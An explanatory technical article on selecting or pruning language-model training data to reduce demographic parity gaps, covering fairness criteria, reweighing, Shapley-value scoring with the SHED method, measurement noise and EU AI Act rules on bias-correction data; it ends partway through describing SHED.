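# Selecting language-model training data for demographic parity

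## Data pruning and demographic parity

Data pruning means removing examples from a training set before training a model on the rest. It differs from model pruning, which deletes weights from a network. Engineers mostly prune data to save computing time or remove bad examples, and they keep the examples that make the model more accurate. The same procedure can instead keep the examples that reduce a measure of how unequally the model treats two groups of people. One such measure comes from demographic parity, which holds when a model gives the favourable answer equally often to each group.

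### Training and pruning a language model

Training a language model takes several stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous corpus. Common Crawl, a common source of this text, holds around 250 billion web pages (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models*). Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller dataset for a particular task. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on instructions paired with good responses, which teaches the model to answer requests.

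Even this last stage can involve tens of thousands of examples and a lot of hardware. He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *SHED*, argue that most of that effort is unnecessary, because pretraining has already supplied the knowledge and instruction tuning only has to teach the model how to respond. Duplicates and low-quality examples can also make the tuned model worse, an observation that motivates *SLAP* (2026), a pruning method for instruction data. In one of He and colleagues' experiments, LLaMA-7B scored 33.16% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, after tuning on a pool of 70,000 instructions, and 35.92% after tuning on 4,000 of them. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of pruning, since 4,000 was the best of twenty subset sizes, but Zhang, Wang and Li (2026), in *Pick the Mixture, Not the Samples*, write that a well-chosen small subset often matches or beats the full pool.

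Albalak and colleagues split every selection method into a utility function, which gives each example a score, and a selection mechanism, which uses the scores to decide which examples to keep. The simplest mechanism ranks the examples and keeps, say, the top tenth. Scores vary widely in how much compute they take. The least demanding kind takes one pass of the model over each example. A more demanding kind uses the example's gradient, the direction in which training on it would push the model's weights. The most demanding scores require training the model repeatedly on different subsets and recording what changes.

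Ranking has a weakness that matters for everything built on it: examples interact. Write $u(S)$ for how much training on the subset $S$ improves the model. Zhang and colleagues define the interaction between examples $i$ and $j$ as

$$\varphi_{ij} = u(\{i,j\}) - u(\{i\}) - u(\{j\}).$$

Two training examples can be worth more or less together than the sum of their separate values. Two near-copies of one instruction are usually worth less, since the second copy adds little. In one study's pool of instruction data, examples from different domains, such as mathematics and code, tended to complement each other, while examples within one domain were partly redundant. The researchers therefore first decided how many examples to take from each domain, then ranked examples only within domains. With Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this beat eight other selection methods by 20 to 54% on their measure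 of improvement. Individual scores therefore at best approximate the value of a subset, and there is no reason to expect fairness scores to be different.

### Measuring the gap between groups

A model that screens CVs from 100 men and 100 women might shortlist 60 of the men and 45 of the women.

Sex is here the protected attribute, the characteristic that defines the groups under comparison. Call it $A$, call the model's decision $\hat{Y}$, and let $\hat{Y}=1$ mean that the applicant makes the shortlist. A group's positive prediction rate is the share of its members who get that outcome:

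$$r_a = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a).$$

The rates are 0.60 for men and 0.45 for women. The signed parity gap, men minus women, is $0.60 - 0.45 = 0.15$, and demographic parity holds when this gap is zero. If the rates were swapped, the signed gap would be −0.15, but the absolute gap, $|r_{\text{men}} - r_{\text{women}}|$, would still be 0.15. Kamiran and Calders (2011) used the signed gap in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* and called it "discrimination".

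Exact equality is hard for a real model to achieve, so people often relax the condition. *Classification*, a chapter by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan in the textbook *Fairness and machine learning*, gives two ways to do this. One allows a small difference $\epsilon$ between the rates. The other requires their ratio to be at least some minimum, and some writers connect a minimum of 0.8 with the "80 percent rule" in American discussions of disparate impact. The women's rate in the example is 75% of the men's, which would be below that minimum.

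The term "positive" often causes confusion because whether a positive outcome is desirable depends on the dataset. For a shortlist, the positive outcome is the one people want. In loan default data, the positive label commonly marks a person who fails to repay, so a high positive prediction rate is unfavorable for the group.

Deleting the protected attribute from the data does not reliably close the gap. Other features carry the same information, weakly on their own but with considerable accuracy in combination, and a CV contains many of them. Kamiran and Calders trained decision trees on Census Income, a dataset of about 49,000 people, to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. The gap between men and women was 16.48 percentage points with sex as a feature and 16.65 without it. On a Dutch census dataset, the same deletion roughly halved the gap, from 34.91 points to 17.92.

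### True labels and rival criteria

Demographic parity does not depend on whether the model's decisions are correct. To measure correctness, suppose every applicant has a true label $Y$, where $Y=1$ means qualified for the job. A group's base rate, $p_a = P(Y=1 \mid A=a)$, is the share of its members who are qualified. The model's true positive rate is the share of qualified applicants it shortlists, and its false positive rate is the share of unqualified applicants it shortlists.

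In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) built two criteria from these and proposed them as replacements for demographic parity.

| Criterion | Condition for groups $a$ and $b$ | In the CV example |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=b)$ | Men and women make the shortlist at the same rate |
| Equality of opportunity | $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=b)$ | Qualified men and qualified women make it at the same rate |
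| Equalized odds | $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=b)$ for $y=0$ and $y=1$ | As above, and unqualified men and women also make it at the same rate |

The shortlist of 60 men and 45 women could receive very different verdicts under these criteria. If 60 of the men are qualified, two possibilities for the women illustrate this.

| | Men (60 qualified) | Women, if 30 are qualified | Women, if 60 are qualified |
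|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified and shortlisted | 48 | 24 | 36 |
| Unqualified and shortlisted | 12 | 21 | 9 |
| Total shortlisted | 60 | 45 | 45 |
| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| False positive rate | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.225 |

If 30 women are qualified, the model satisfies equalized odds exactly, and the whole gap of 0.15 comes from the difference in base rates. The arithmetic is general. Any group's positive prediction rate is

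$$r_a = \text{TPR}_a \, p_a + \text{FPR}_a \, (1 - p_a),$$

so when both groups have the same error rates, the gap is $(\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})(p_{\text{men}} - p_{\text{women}})$, here $0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.15$. If 60 women are qualified, the base rates are equal and the gap has a different cause: the model overlooks qualified women more often than qualified men. The parity gap alone cannot separate these two situations.

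They also call for different approaches to pruning. With 60 qualified women, a perfectly accurate model would shortlist 60 of each sex, so greater accuracy and a smaller gap can go together. With 30 qualified women, a perfect model would shortlist 60 men and 30 women. Its gap would be 0.30, twice that of the flawed model, and closing it would require at least 30 wrong decisions among the 200. One of Hardt and colleagues' two objections to demographic parity is that it rules out the ideal prediction when base rates differ. The other is that it permits carelessness. A model could choose men as before and then draw 60 women by lot. The parity gap would be zero, even though the model would pick, on average, 18 of the 30 qualified women and 42 of the 70 unqualified ones.

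Both objections are sound, but they depend on the true labels. If "qualified" means "hired by this company in the past", the label may reflect the prejudice that someone is trying to remove, and matching error rates against it achieves little. Demographic parity is appealing partly because it needs no true labels and is usually the easiest criterion to handle mathematically.

### Balanced accuracy and AUC

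A model that flips a coin for every applicant satisfies demographic parity in expectation. A parity gap therefore means little without a measure of how good the decisions are. Accuracy, the share of correct decisions, is a poor measure when one label is rare. If only 10 of 200 applicants are qualified, a model that rejects everybody is 95% accurate.

Balanced accuracy corrects for this. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, give it as the mean of the true positive rate and the true negative rate, where the true negative rate is the share of negative cases that the model correctly rejects:

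$$\text{BA} = \frac{\text{TPR} + \text{TNR}}{2}.$$

The model that rejects everybody has a true positive rate of 0 and a true negative rate of 1, so its balanced accuracy is 50%. A model that shortlists people at random with probability $q$ also scores 50%, because its two rates are $q$ and $1-q$, which average one half. Chance performance is therefore 50%, and a model that scores 55% is weak whatever its parity gap. If 30 women are qualified, the CV model has a true positive rate of 0.80 and a true negative rate of 0.70, which gives a balanced accuracy of 75%. The *sklearn.metrics.balanced_accuracy_score* function in the Python library scikit-learn has an option that rescales the score so that chance is 0.

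AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, applies to models that produce a score before a decision. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the cut-off for a positive decision changes. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The parity gap generally depends on the cut-off but AUC does not, so a recruiter who lowers the cut-off can change the gap without changing the model or its AUC.

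### From reweighing to a parity score

The idea of repairing a model's behaviour by repairing its training data is older than large language models. Kamiran and Calders worked with tables of people and ordinary classifiers such as decision trees. In their method of reweighing, every combination of group and label gets a weight,

$$W(a,y) = \frac{P(A=a)\,P(Y=y)}{P(A=a,\,Y=y)},$$

which is the frequency the combination would have if group and label were unrelated, divided by the frequency it actually has. Suppose the 200 CVs were training data, with 60 qualified men and 30 qualified women. Each qualified woman would count 1.5 times and each qualified man 0.75 times, each unqualified woman about 0.79 times and each unqualified man about 1.38 times. Both groups then have a weighted base rate of 0.45. AIF360, a software toolkit for fairness, includes the method.

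Some learning algorithms cannot use weights, so Kamiran and Calders also tried resampling. One variant, which comes close to pruning, removes some negative examples from the disadvantaged group and some positive examples from the favoured group, starting with those nearest the boundary between the two labels. It also duplicates borderline positive examples from the disadvantaged group and borderline negative examples from the favoured group. On Census Income, it cut a decision tree's demographic parity gap from 16.48 points to 3.32, while accuracy fell from 86.05% to 84.3%. These results are for small classifiers on tabular data, where every row has a group and a label, as few instruction datasets do.

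Data valuation arose from a different question, how to pay people for the data they contribute. In *What is your data worth?*, Ghorbani and Zou (2019) proposed scoring each example by its Shapley value, a quantity from game theory. This is the example's average contribution to the trained model's performance, taken over every order in which the examples could be added. They tested the method on classifiers for medical records and images. Mislabelled examples ranked near the bottom, and in a cancer-prediction task, removing the lowest-valued patients from the training data improved the model.

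Ghorbani and Zou stated explicitly that an example's value depends on the learning algorithm, the rest of the data and the metric used to evaluate the model. If the metric changes, the same example can move from the top of the ranking to the bottom. A value function assigns each training subset a score, usually the accuracy of the model trained on it, though other metrics can be used.

He and colleagues carried Shapley values over to instruction tuning in 2024, scoring representatives of clusters so that the computation stayed affordable. In a short discussion after their experiments they suggested another value function for anyone who wants demographic parity,

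$$v(S) = -\,|r_{\text{men}} - r_{\text{women}}|,$$

with both rates measured on the model after fine-tuning on the subset $S$. A model with the CV screener's shortlist would get −0.15, and the best possible value is zero. They did not try it. Their own experiments used accuracy as the value function, and they left fairness to later work.

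## Writing the disparity as a value function

The proposal by He and colleagues fits on one line, but that line alone is not enough to compute it. A positive prediction rate depends on which answer counts as positive, who belongs to which group, which cases the model sees, and how generated text is converted to a 0 or a 1. These choices can change the measured gap as much as the training data does, so an engineer has to make them before scoring any example.

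### The outcome, the groups and the cases

When a task has only two possible answers, the absolute gap is the same whichever one counts as positive. In the CV example, 60% of the men and 45% of the women are shortlisted, so 40% and 55% are rejected, and the gap is 0.15 in both cases. The ratio of the rates does change, from 0.75 for shortlisting to 0.73 for rejection. Equality of opportunity also changes meaning, because with rejection as the positive outcome it compares how often the model correctly rejects unqualified men and unqualified women. When a task has more than two answers, one must be chosen as the positive outcome, and the gap can depend on that choice. For example, a model that assigns occupations might label men and women as surgeons at equal rates but still have a large gap for nurses.

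The ratio is more informative than the difference when the outcome is rare. If a fraud detector flags 6% of older customers and 4% of younger ones, the difference is only 0.02, but older customers are 1.5 times as likely to be flagged. *Fairness-Aware Data Valuation for Supervised Learning* (Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues, 2023) uses the ratio to measure parity in bank-fraud detection.

With two groups there is only one gap, but with three or more, a value function has to combine several gaps into one number. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) lists several ways to do this, including the highest rate minus the lowest, the average distance from the mean, and the variance. Highest minus lowest is the easiest to explain, but it ignores every group in between, so a training example that helps only a middle group is given no value. Defining groups by more than one attribute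 also makes them small very quickly. In the Census Income data, some combinations of race and sex contain fewer than 50 people, and many combinations of race and ten-year age band contain exactly one person, so their positive prediction rate can only be 0 or 1.

Only the evaluation cases need group labels. The training pool can consist of instructions that mention no people, such as ones about sorting algorithms or cooking, because the value function measures how the model treats the evaluation cases after training. Reweighing, by contrast, needs a group and a label for every training row.

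The evaluation cases should resemble the ones the model will meet in use. If the men in the set applied mostly for junior posts and the women for senior ones, part of the gap would come from the difference in posts. The evaluation cases can still come from a different source than the training data. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver (2023), in *Towards Algorithmic Fairness by means of Instance-level Data Re-weighting*, trained an image classifier to recognise sex from faces and weighted the examples in its large, biased training set by scores computed on a small, balanced set. The difference between men's and women's true positive rates fell from 0.26 to 0.03. But their test images came from the same balanced collection as the evaluation images, which probably made the result better than it would have been on images from another source.

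A parity experiment should not use its evaluation cases again as test cases. He and colleagues did this when they computed their accuracy scores on 10% of the MMLU test set and then reported results on MMLU.

### Where the group labels come from

Applicants may have stated their sex or ethnicity on a form. If they did not, an analyst can guess it from names or other clues, but the guesses bias the measured gap. For example, if there are equal numbers of men and women, with positive rates of 0.60 and 0.45, and a tool mislabels 10% of each, the apparent men have a positive rate of $0.9 \times 0.60 + 0.1 \times 0.45 = 0.585$ and the apparent women have a rate of 0.465. The measured gap is then 0.12 instead of 0.15.

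This sort of error is fairly harmless for data selection because it multiplies every subset's gap by 0.8, which keeps their order the same. Errors that correlate with the model's decisions are worse. If the tool mistakes women with traditionally male careers for men, and the model favours those careers, the measured gap can be too large by an amount that differs between subsets. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) derives the resulting error for a broad family of group measures and provides parameters that analysts can use to estimate its plausible range.

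Whether using such labels is lawful in the European Union depends on the attribute. Data protection law defines "special categories" of personal data, which an annotated text of *Article 4a* of the EU AI Act lists as race, ethnicity, health, sex life, sexual orientation, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetic data, and biometric data used to identify a person. Sex and age are not on the list, so comparing men with women falls under the ordinary rules.

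Article 4a itself is new. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) created it by moving an existing permission out of Article 10(5) and widening it. IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, dates the change to 27 July 2026. Before then only providers of high-risk AI systems, the companies that develop them, could use special-category data to find and correct bias. Now the companies that deploy those systems can as well, and so can providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The processing must be strictly necessary, and six conditions apply:

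- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, cannot do the job effectively.
- Technical limits restrict re-use, and security is state of the art, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
- No other party receives the data or gets access to it.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
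- Its records explain why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not do.

The condition about synthetic data could matter a lot for text. If CVs with swapped names measure the gap well enough, a company may find it hard to argue that it needs real ethnicity records. Deleting the labels creates another problem, because anyone who wants to repeat the measurement a year later will have to collect them again.

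The article permits but does not require these newly included companies to look for bias. The wider duties for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The permission is available earlier so that providers can prepare.

### From text to a prediction

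A conventional classifier outputs a number for each class, but an instruction-tuned model outputs text. The simplest way to get a prediction from that text is to ask the model a yes-or-no question about whether the applicant should be shortlisted and count each yes as a positive prediction.

Some answers will be neither yes nor no, because the model may refuse, ask for more information or write a paragraph of pros and cons. Suppose 60 of 100 men get a yes and 5 get an unusable answer, while 45 of 100 women get a yes and 20 get an unusable answer. Dropping the unusable answers gives rates of 60/95 and 45/80, a gap of about 0.07. Counting them as "not shortlisted" gives a gap of 0.15. The second figure is closer to what happens to the applicants, because those without a usable answer are not shortlisted.

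The alternative is to skip the text and read the probabilities that the model assigns to its next token, the next word or piece of a word. For applicant $x$,

$$p(x) = \frac{P(\text{yes} \mid x)}{P(\text{yes} \mid x) + P(\text{no} \mid x)},$$

where each probability should include variants such as "Yes" with a capital letter. The prediction is positive if $p(x)$ is at least 0.5, or some other cut-off chosen in advance. This needs only one pass of the model per case and gives the same result each time. It can mislead when the model would normally reason for several sentences before deciding, or refuse, because the probabilities of an immediate yes or no may then have little to do with its eventual answer. A comparison with generated answers on a sample of cases would reveal this. Both methods assume that one answer is favourable, which a request for a poem does not offer.

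### Parity or equality of opportunity

Equality of opportunity can be written as a value function in the same way, as minus the absolute difference between the groups' true positive rates. The choice between it and demographic parity depends mostly on how far the labels in the evaluation set can be trusted.

Suppose 60 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women could do a job, but past managers hired all 60 of the qualified men and only 30 of the qualified women. The data records "hired" as the true label. A model that copies the managers exactly has a true positive rate of 1 for both sexes, so its score for equality of opportunity is 0, the best possible, and no change to the training data could improve it. Only its parity gap, 0.30, shows the discrimination. This is the strongest argument for demographic parity, but it assumes that the two groups are about equally qualified.

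Now suppose the label comes from a reliable laboratory test for a disease that 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women have. Patients need the model to detect the disease equally often in sick men and sick women. To give both groups the same rate of positive diagnoses, the model would have to diagnose healthy women or miss sick men, and a parity value function would give high scores to the training examples that cause those errors. Equality of opportunity is the better objective here, and a perfect model maximizes it.

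Many labels lie between these cases. Whether someone repaid a loan is a fact, but the bank knows it only for the people it lent to. A company with doubtful labels can sometimes collect better ones, since only the evaluation set needs them. It might ask a panel to reassess a few hundred CVs with the names removed, then measure equality of opportunity against the panel's judgements while the training pool keeps its historical labels.

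Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver describe demographic parity as the weakest of the three common criteria and build their method on equality of opportunity and equalized odds. "Weakest" is a little misleading, because the CV screener with 30 qualified women satisfies equalized odds exactly and still fails parity.

### The value function and its smooth version

For any two groups, the parity objective is

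$$v(P) = -\,|X_1 - X_2|,$$

where $P$ is the training subset and $X_1$ and $X_2$ are the two positive prediction rates after fine-tuning. The maximum is 0 and the minimum is −1, when one group always gets the positive outcome and the other never does. The minus sign is there because selection procedures look for high values.

The parity objective is computed from the trained model's decisions, not the dataset's statistics, so it avoids a common objection to fixing bias through data. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026), which builds fairness constraints into the training of language-model reward models (models that grade answers), objects to filtering and balancing data because a dataset with fair statistics need not produce a fair model. A dataset with equal numbers of men and women, for example, can still produce an unfair one. However, a good parity score on the evaluation set does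 not guarantee parity in other cases.

Because $v$ uses the absolute value of the gap, an example's contribution depends on the rest of the subset. An example that lowers the men's rate by 0.01 adds 0.01 to $v$ while the men are ahead and subtracts 0.01 once the women are. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver instead use signed gaps, scoring an example by its effect on the disadvantaged group's true positive rate minus its effect on the other group's. This is easier to compute because the two effects are separate quantities. But a signed objective keeps increasing past parity, so a model that favoured women by 0.15 would score higher than a fair one. Somebody therefore has to watch for when the correction has gone far enough.

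Hard decisions cause a further difficulty. If training moves an applicant's probability of a yes from 0.40 to 0.49, the decision stays no and the gap stays where it was. Methods that use gradients get no signal at all, since a tiny change in the weights almost never flips a decision. The usual fix is to replace the decisions with probabilities:

$$\tilde{v}(P) = -\left|\frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i \in G_1} p(x_i) - \frac{1}{n_2}\sum_{i \in G_2} p(x_i)\right|,$$

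where $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the two groups of evaluation cases and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are their sizes. Sattigeri, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Infinitesimal Jackknife*, use this surrogate, without the minus sign, for classifiers. The absolute value still has a corner at exactly zero, which they report rarely matters in practice. They also found that estimating the gap on held-out validation cases gave better results than estimating it on the training data.

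The surrogate can be zero when the real gap is not. Suppose the model gives 60% of the men a probability of 0.60 and the rest 0.35, while it gives 40% of the women 0.80 and the rest 0.30. Both means are 0.50, so $\tilde{v} = 0$. But at a cut-off of 0.5, the model shortlists 60% of the men and 40% of the women. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) raises the same problem for regression, where groups can have equal average predictions and quite different distributions.

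Other surrogates have worse problems. *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) examines several for classifiers, including the covariance between group membership and distance from the decision boundary, and gives counterexamples where that covariance is zero but parity fails. The cause is often a few cases very far from the boundary, which can dominate any unbounded measure. This is a reason to average a language model's probabilities rather than the raw scores behind them. Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, no single case in a group of 500 can shift the group's mean by more than 0.002. Whichever surrogate guides the selection, the final result to report is the gap in actual decisions.

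### The constant-prediction trap

A model that answers yes to everyone has $X_1 = X_2 = 1$, and one that answers no to everyone has $X_1 = X_2 = 0$, so both reach the maximum value, $v = 0$. *Using Property Elicitation to Understand the Impacts of Fairness Regularizers* (2023) notes that these two constant predictions optimise a parity penalty on any data.

When used for data selection, this value function penalizes the best examples. Suppose a model answers yes to every CV before fine-tuning, so its value is 0. Fine-tuning on a batch of examples that teach it what a qualified applicant looks like turns it into the familiar CV screener and lowers its value to −0.15, so the batch scores −0.15. A batch in which every answer is "yes" would leave the model unchanged and score 0. Selecting the higher-scoring batch therefore produces a dataset that teaches the model nothing.

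A model that always answers yes also satisfies equality of opportunity and equalized odds, since its true and false positive rates are 1 in both groups. Sattigeri and colleagues warn that optimising a fairness measure alone will probably give fair but inaccurate classifiers, and one of Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver's experiments seems to be an example. They weighted the training data of tree-based classifiers on German Credit, a dataset of loan applicants, to reduce the equalized-odds gap between age groups. The gap fell from 0.345 to 0.003 and accuracy fell only from 0.704 to 0.681, but macro-F1, which gives good and bad credit risks equal importance, fell from 0.524 to 0.353. A classifier that had moved towards giving nearly everybody the more common answer would show this pattern.

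Reducing the gap does not always lower macro-F1. On the Census Income data, with sex as the protected attribute, the same method cut the gap from 0.278 to 0.001 while macro-F1 stayed at 0.68.

### Putting performance back in

The obvious remedy is to include performance in the objective:

$$v = \text{accuracy} - w \times \text{gap}.$$

The weight $w$ sets how much the gap counts relative to accuracy. At $w = 1$, reducing the gap by one point counts as much as raising accuracy by one point. Three models illustrate the tradeoff: a constant model with accuracy 0.50 and no gap, a useful model with accuracy 0.80 and gap 0.15, and a fairer model with slightly lower accuracy than the useful one.

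| $w$ | Constant model (0.50, gap 0) | Useful model (0.80, gap 0.15) | Fairer model (0.78, gap 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.63 |

The constant model scores higher than the useful one once $w$ exceeds $(0.80 - 0.50)/0.15 = 2$, but higher than the fairer one only once $w$ exceeds 5.6. A large weight is thus most dangerous early in the selection, before any subset produces an accurate model with a fairly small gap. Some papers instead put a weight $\lambda$ on the gap and $1-\lambda$ on the error rate. This objective is equivalent when $w = \lambda/(1-\lambda)$, so the threshold of 2 becomes $\lambda = 2/3$.

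These thresholds assume that half the cases are positive. If 70% of cases share a label, a constant model that predicts that label has accuracy 0.70 and scores higher than the useful model once $w$ exceeds 0.67. If 95% share a label, the constant model scores higher at any weight, even zero. Balanced accuracy is safer to use in the formula because it is 0.50 for any constant model.

The other remedy is an accuracy floor: minimise the gap among models that reach, say, 0.75. As a rule for choosing between a handful of finished subsets this works well, and a manager can understand it. As a score for single examples it behaves badly, because whichever example happens to lift the model over the floor gets enormous credit. A gradual penalty is better,

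$$v = -\text{gap} - c \times \max(0,\ 0.75 - \text{accuracy}).$$

With $c = 2$, the constant model scores −0.50 and the useful one −0.15. With $c$ below 0.6, the constant model scores higher again. Neither remedy helps if no model can both meet the floor and keep the gap small. *Improved Adversarial Learning for Fair Classification* (2019) describes the extreme case for logistic regression, where group and label are so highly correlated that the only way to satisfy parity is to assign labels at random. Milder differences in base rates also make some loss of performance unavoidable under parity.

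Shapley values add up across objectives, so an example's score under the weighted sum is its accuracy score minus $w$ times its gap score. An engineer can compute both scores once and try many weights without retraining. Scores under the floor can't be split this way, but an engineer can still test different floors without retraining by storing the accuracy and both positive prediction rates of every model trained to compute the scores.

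Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver blend at a later stage, by giving each training example the weight $(1-\alpha) + \alpha w_i$, where $w_i$ is its fairness weight. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives ordinary training, and $\alpha = 1$ uses the fairness weights alone. On German Credit, each step towards fairness lowered performance. On Census Income by race, and on the criminal-justice dataset COMPAS by sex, larger values of $\alpha$ made the classifiers fairer at about the same accuracy and macro-F1.

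### Fairness-Aware Data Valuation

Pombal and colleagues combine performance and fairness in the score of each example, without measuring a gap at all. Example $i$ gets a performance value $v_{y_i}$ and a fairness value $v_{z_i}$, joined in one of two ways:

$$U_i = \alpha v_{y_i} + (1-\alpha) v_{z_i} \qquad \text{or} \qquad U_i = v_{y_i}^{\alpha}\, v_{z_i}^{1-\alpha}.$$

If an example has a performance value of 0.9 and a fairness value of 0, the sum with $\alpha = 0.5$ gives it 0.45 and the product gives it 0. The product therefore suits someone who does not want performance gains from examples with no fairness value.

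Both values are entropies, which measure how uncertain a model's prediction is. For a predicted probability $p$, the entropy is $-p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$, which is 1 at $p = 0.5$ and about 0.29 at $p = 0.95$. The performance value is the entropy of a model that predicts the label, on the theory that an example adds little to training if the model already predicts its label confidently. The fairness value is the entropy of a second model, trained to predict the protected attribute. High entropy in this model means that the example contains little information about the person's group.

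They tested this on a table of more than 500,000 bank account applications, about 1% of them fraudulent, with age as the protected attribute. One version discarded honest applications from the age group with less fraud, starting with the lowest utility, until both groups had the same fraud rate. Another kept every application and used the utilities as weights. After each treatment, they trained 25 LightGBM models, which are ensembles of decision trees, and recorded how much fraud each caught at a false positive rate of 5%. The best compromises between performance and fairness came at $\alpha$ around 0.5. At best, fairness improved by 40 percentage points over a baseline, while performance fell by less than one point.

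The method roughly doubles the training time, while Shapley values would require many more runs. It also gives no special advantage to a constant model. However, its connection to parity is looser. An example with high utility does not necessarily reduce the gap, and only the final test can show whether the selection did. The method has two other drawbacks for pruning instruction data. Weighting examples worked better than discarding them, and the second model needs a group label for every training example, which instruction datasets seldom have.

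### How noisy the gap is

Even a sensible objective is only as good as the measurement behind it. With 500 evaluation cases per group and positive rates near one half, each rate has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.25/500} \approx 0.022$. The gap is the difference of two independent rates, so its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{500} + \frac{0.25}{500}} \approx 0.032.$$

A perfectly fair model will show a gap of more than 0.06 about one time in twenty. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take 5,000 cases per group.

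Taking the absolute value of the gap adds a bias to the noise. When the true gap is zero, the signed gap averages zero over many evaluation sets, but the absolute gap cannot be negative and averages $0.032 \times \sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.025$. A fair model therefore gets an average value of −0.025 instead of 0. Lum and colleagues show that several common measures of disparity have the same bias, which follows from Jensen's inequality (the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average). The bias grows with the number of groups. By the same calculation, the highest rate minus the lowest would average about 0.05 for five equally treated groups and 0.07 for ten.

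Bootstrapping, which repeats the measurement on random resamples of the cases, does not fix this. Each resample adds noise, and Lum and colleagues found that the resulting intervals often miss the true disparity. They correct the variance between groups by subtracting the part due to sampling. For two groups, this means squaring the gap and subtracting the squared standard error, here 0.001. After taking the square root, a measured gap of 0.15 becomes 0.147. For a measured gap of 0.03, the corrected square is slightly negative, so there is no sign of a real difference.

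Equality of opportunity is noisier because it uses only the truly positive cases. If 150 of the 500 in each group are qualified, the standard error rises to as much as 0.058. *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?* (2023) shows this noise in classifiers that predict people's occupations. On the smallest samples, of 10,000 people, the test set contained only 41 predicted surgeons, and the gender gap in true positive rates changed sign from one sample to another. The parity gap was steadier, and the paper recommends it for small datasets, which is a practical reason to use parity even where the labels are good.

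A single training example will usually move the gap by far less than 0.032, so the measurements look hopeless at first. They are less so if the engineer compares models on the same evaluation cases. Two models trained on overlapping subsets make the same decision about most applicants, and those applicants cancel out of the comparison. Suppose the models disagree on 20 of the 500 cases in each group, as often in one direction as in the other. The change in the gap then has a standard error of

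$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.04}{500}} \approx 0.013,$$

against 0.045 if each model had its own fresh set of cases. Reusing the cases is worth as much here as having 12.5 times as many.

Averaging probabilities instead of hard decisions also reduces the standard error. If $p(x)$ has a standard deviation of 0.25 within each group, the surrogate gap has a standard error of 0.016, half that of the gap in hard decisions. Neither method removes the randomness of training. Two runs on the same subset, with the examples in a different order, can produce models that make different decisions, and measuring how much they differ requires repeated runs.

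## Scoring clusters of training data with Shapley values

One training example rarely changes the parity gap measurably, but a few hundred similar examples might, which is a good reason to score training data in clusters. SHED, a method by He and colleagues, scores clusters using Shapley values.

### The Shapley value

For an example $i$ in a pool $D$ and a value function $v$, the Shapley value, or average contribution over all orders, is

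$$S_i = \sum_{P \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|P|!\,(|D|-|P|-1)!}{|D|!}\,\bigl(v(P \cup \{i\}) - v(P)\bigr).$$

The difference in brackets is what $i$ adds to a subset $P$. The fraction in front is the share of orderings in which exactly the members of $P$ come before $i$.

The scores of all the examples sum to $v(D) - v(\emptyset)$, where $v(\emptyset)$ is the value of the model before fine-tuning. If the gap is 0.15 before fine-tuning and 0.05 after training on the whole pool, the parity scores sum to 0.10. If training on the whole pool leaves the absolute gap unchanged, they sum to zero, even if some examples widen it a lot and others narrow it.

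Nobody computes the formula exactly for a real dataset. A pool of only 20 examples has more than a million subsets, and each one needs its own training run.

### How SHED works

SHED makes the calculation affordable by scoring one example per cluster and by removing examples many at a time. With the settings that He and colleagues used, it goes like this:

1. A Sentence Transformers model turns each training example into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together.
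2. The K-means algorithm sorts the embeddings into 3,000 clusters. For a pool of 70,000 instructions, that is about 23 per cluster.
3. The example nearest the centre of each cluster becomes its proxy.
4. The engineer fine-tunes the model on all 3,000 proxies for one epoch and measures $v$, then removes 60 proxies, fine-tunes the original model on the other 2,940 and measures $v$ again. The drop in $v$ is the joint contribution of the 60, and each of them gets one sixtieth of it. This continues until no proxies are left.
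5. The whole of step 4 happens ten times, and each proxy's score is its average over the ten passes. Its cluster inherits the score.
6. The final dataset comes from the clusters in one of two ways. The engineer can take everything from the best cluster, then the next best, until there are enough examples. Or the engineer can draw from all the clusters at random, with probabilities that rise with the score.

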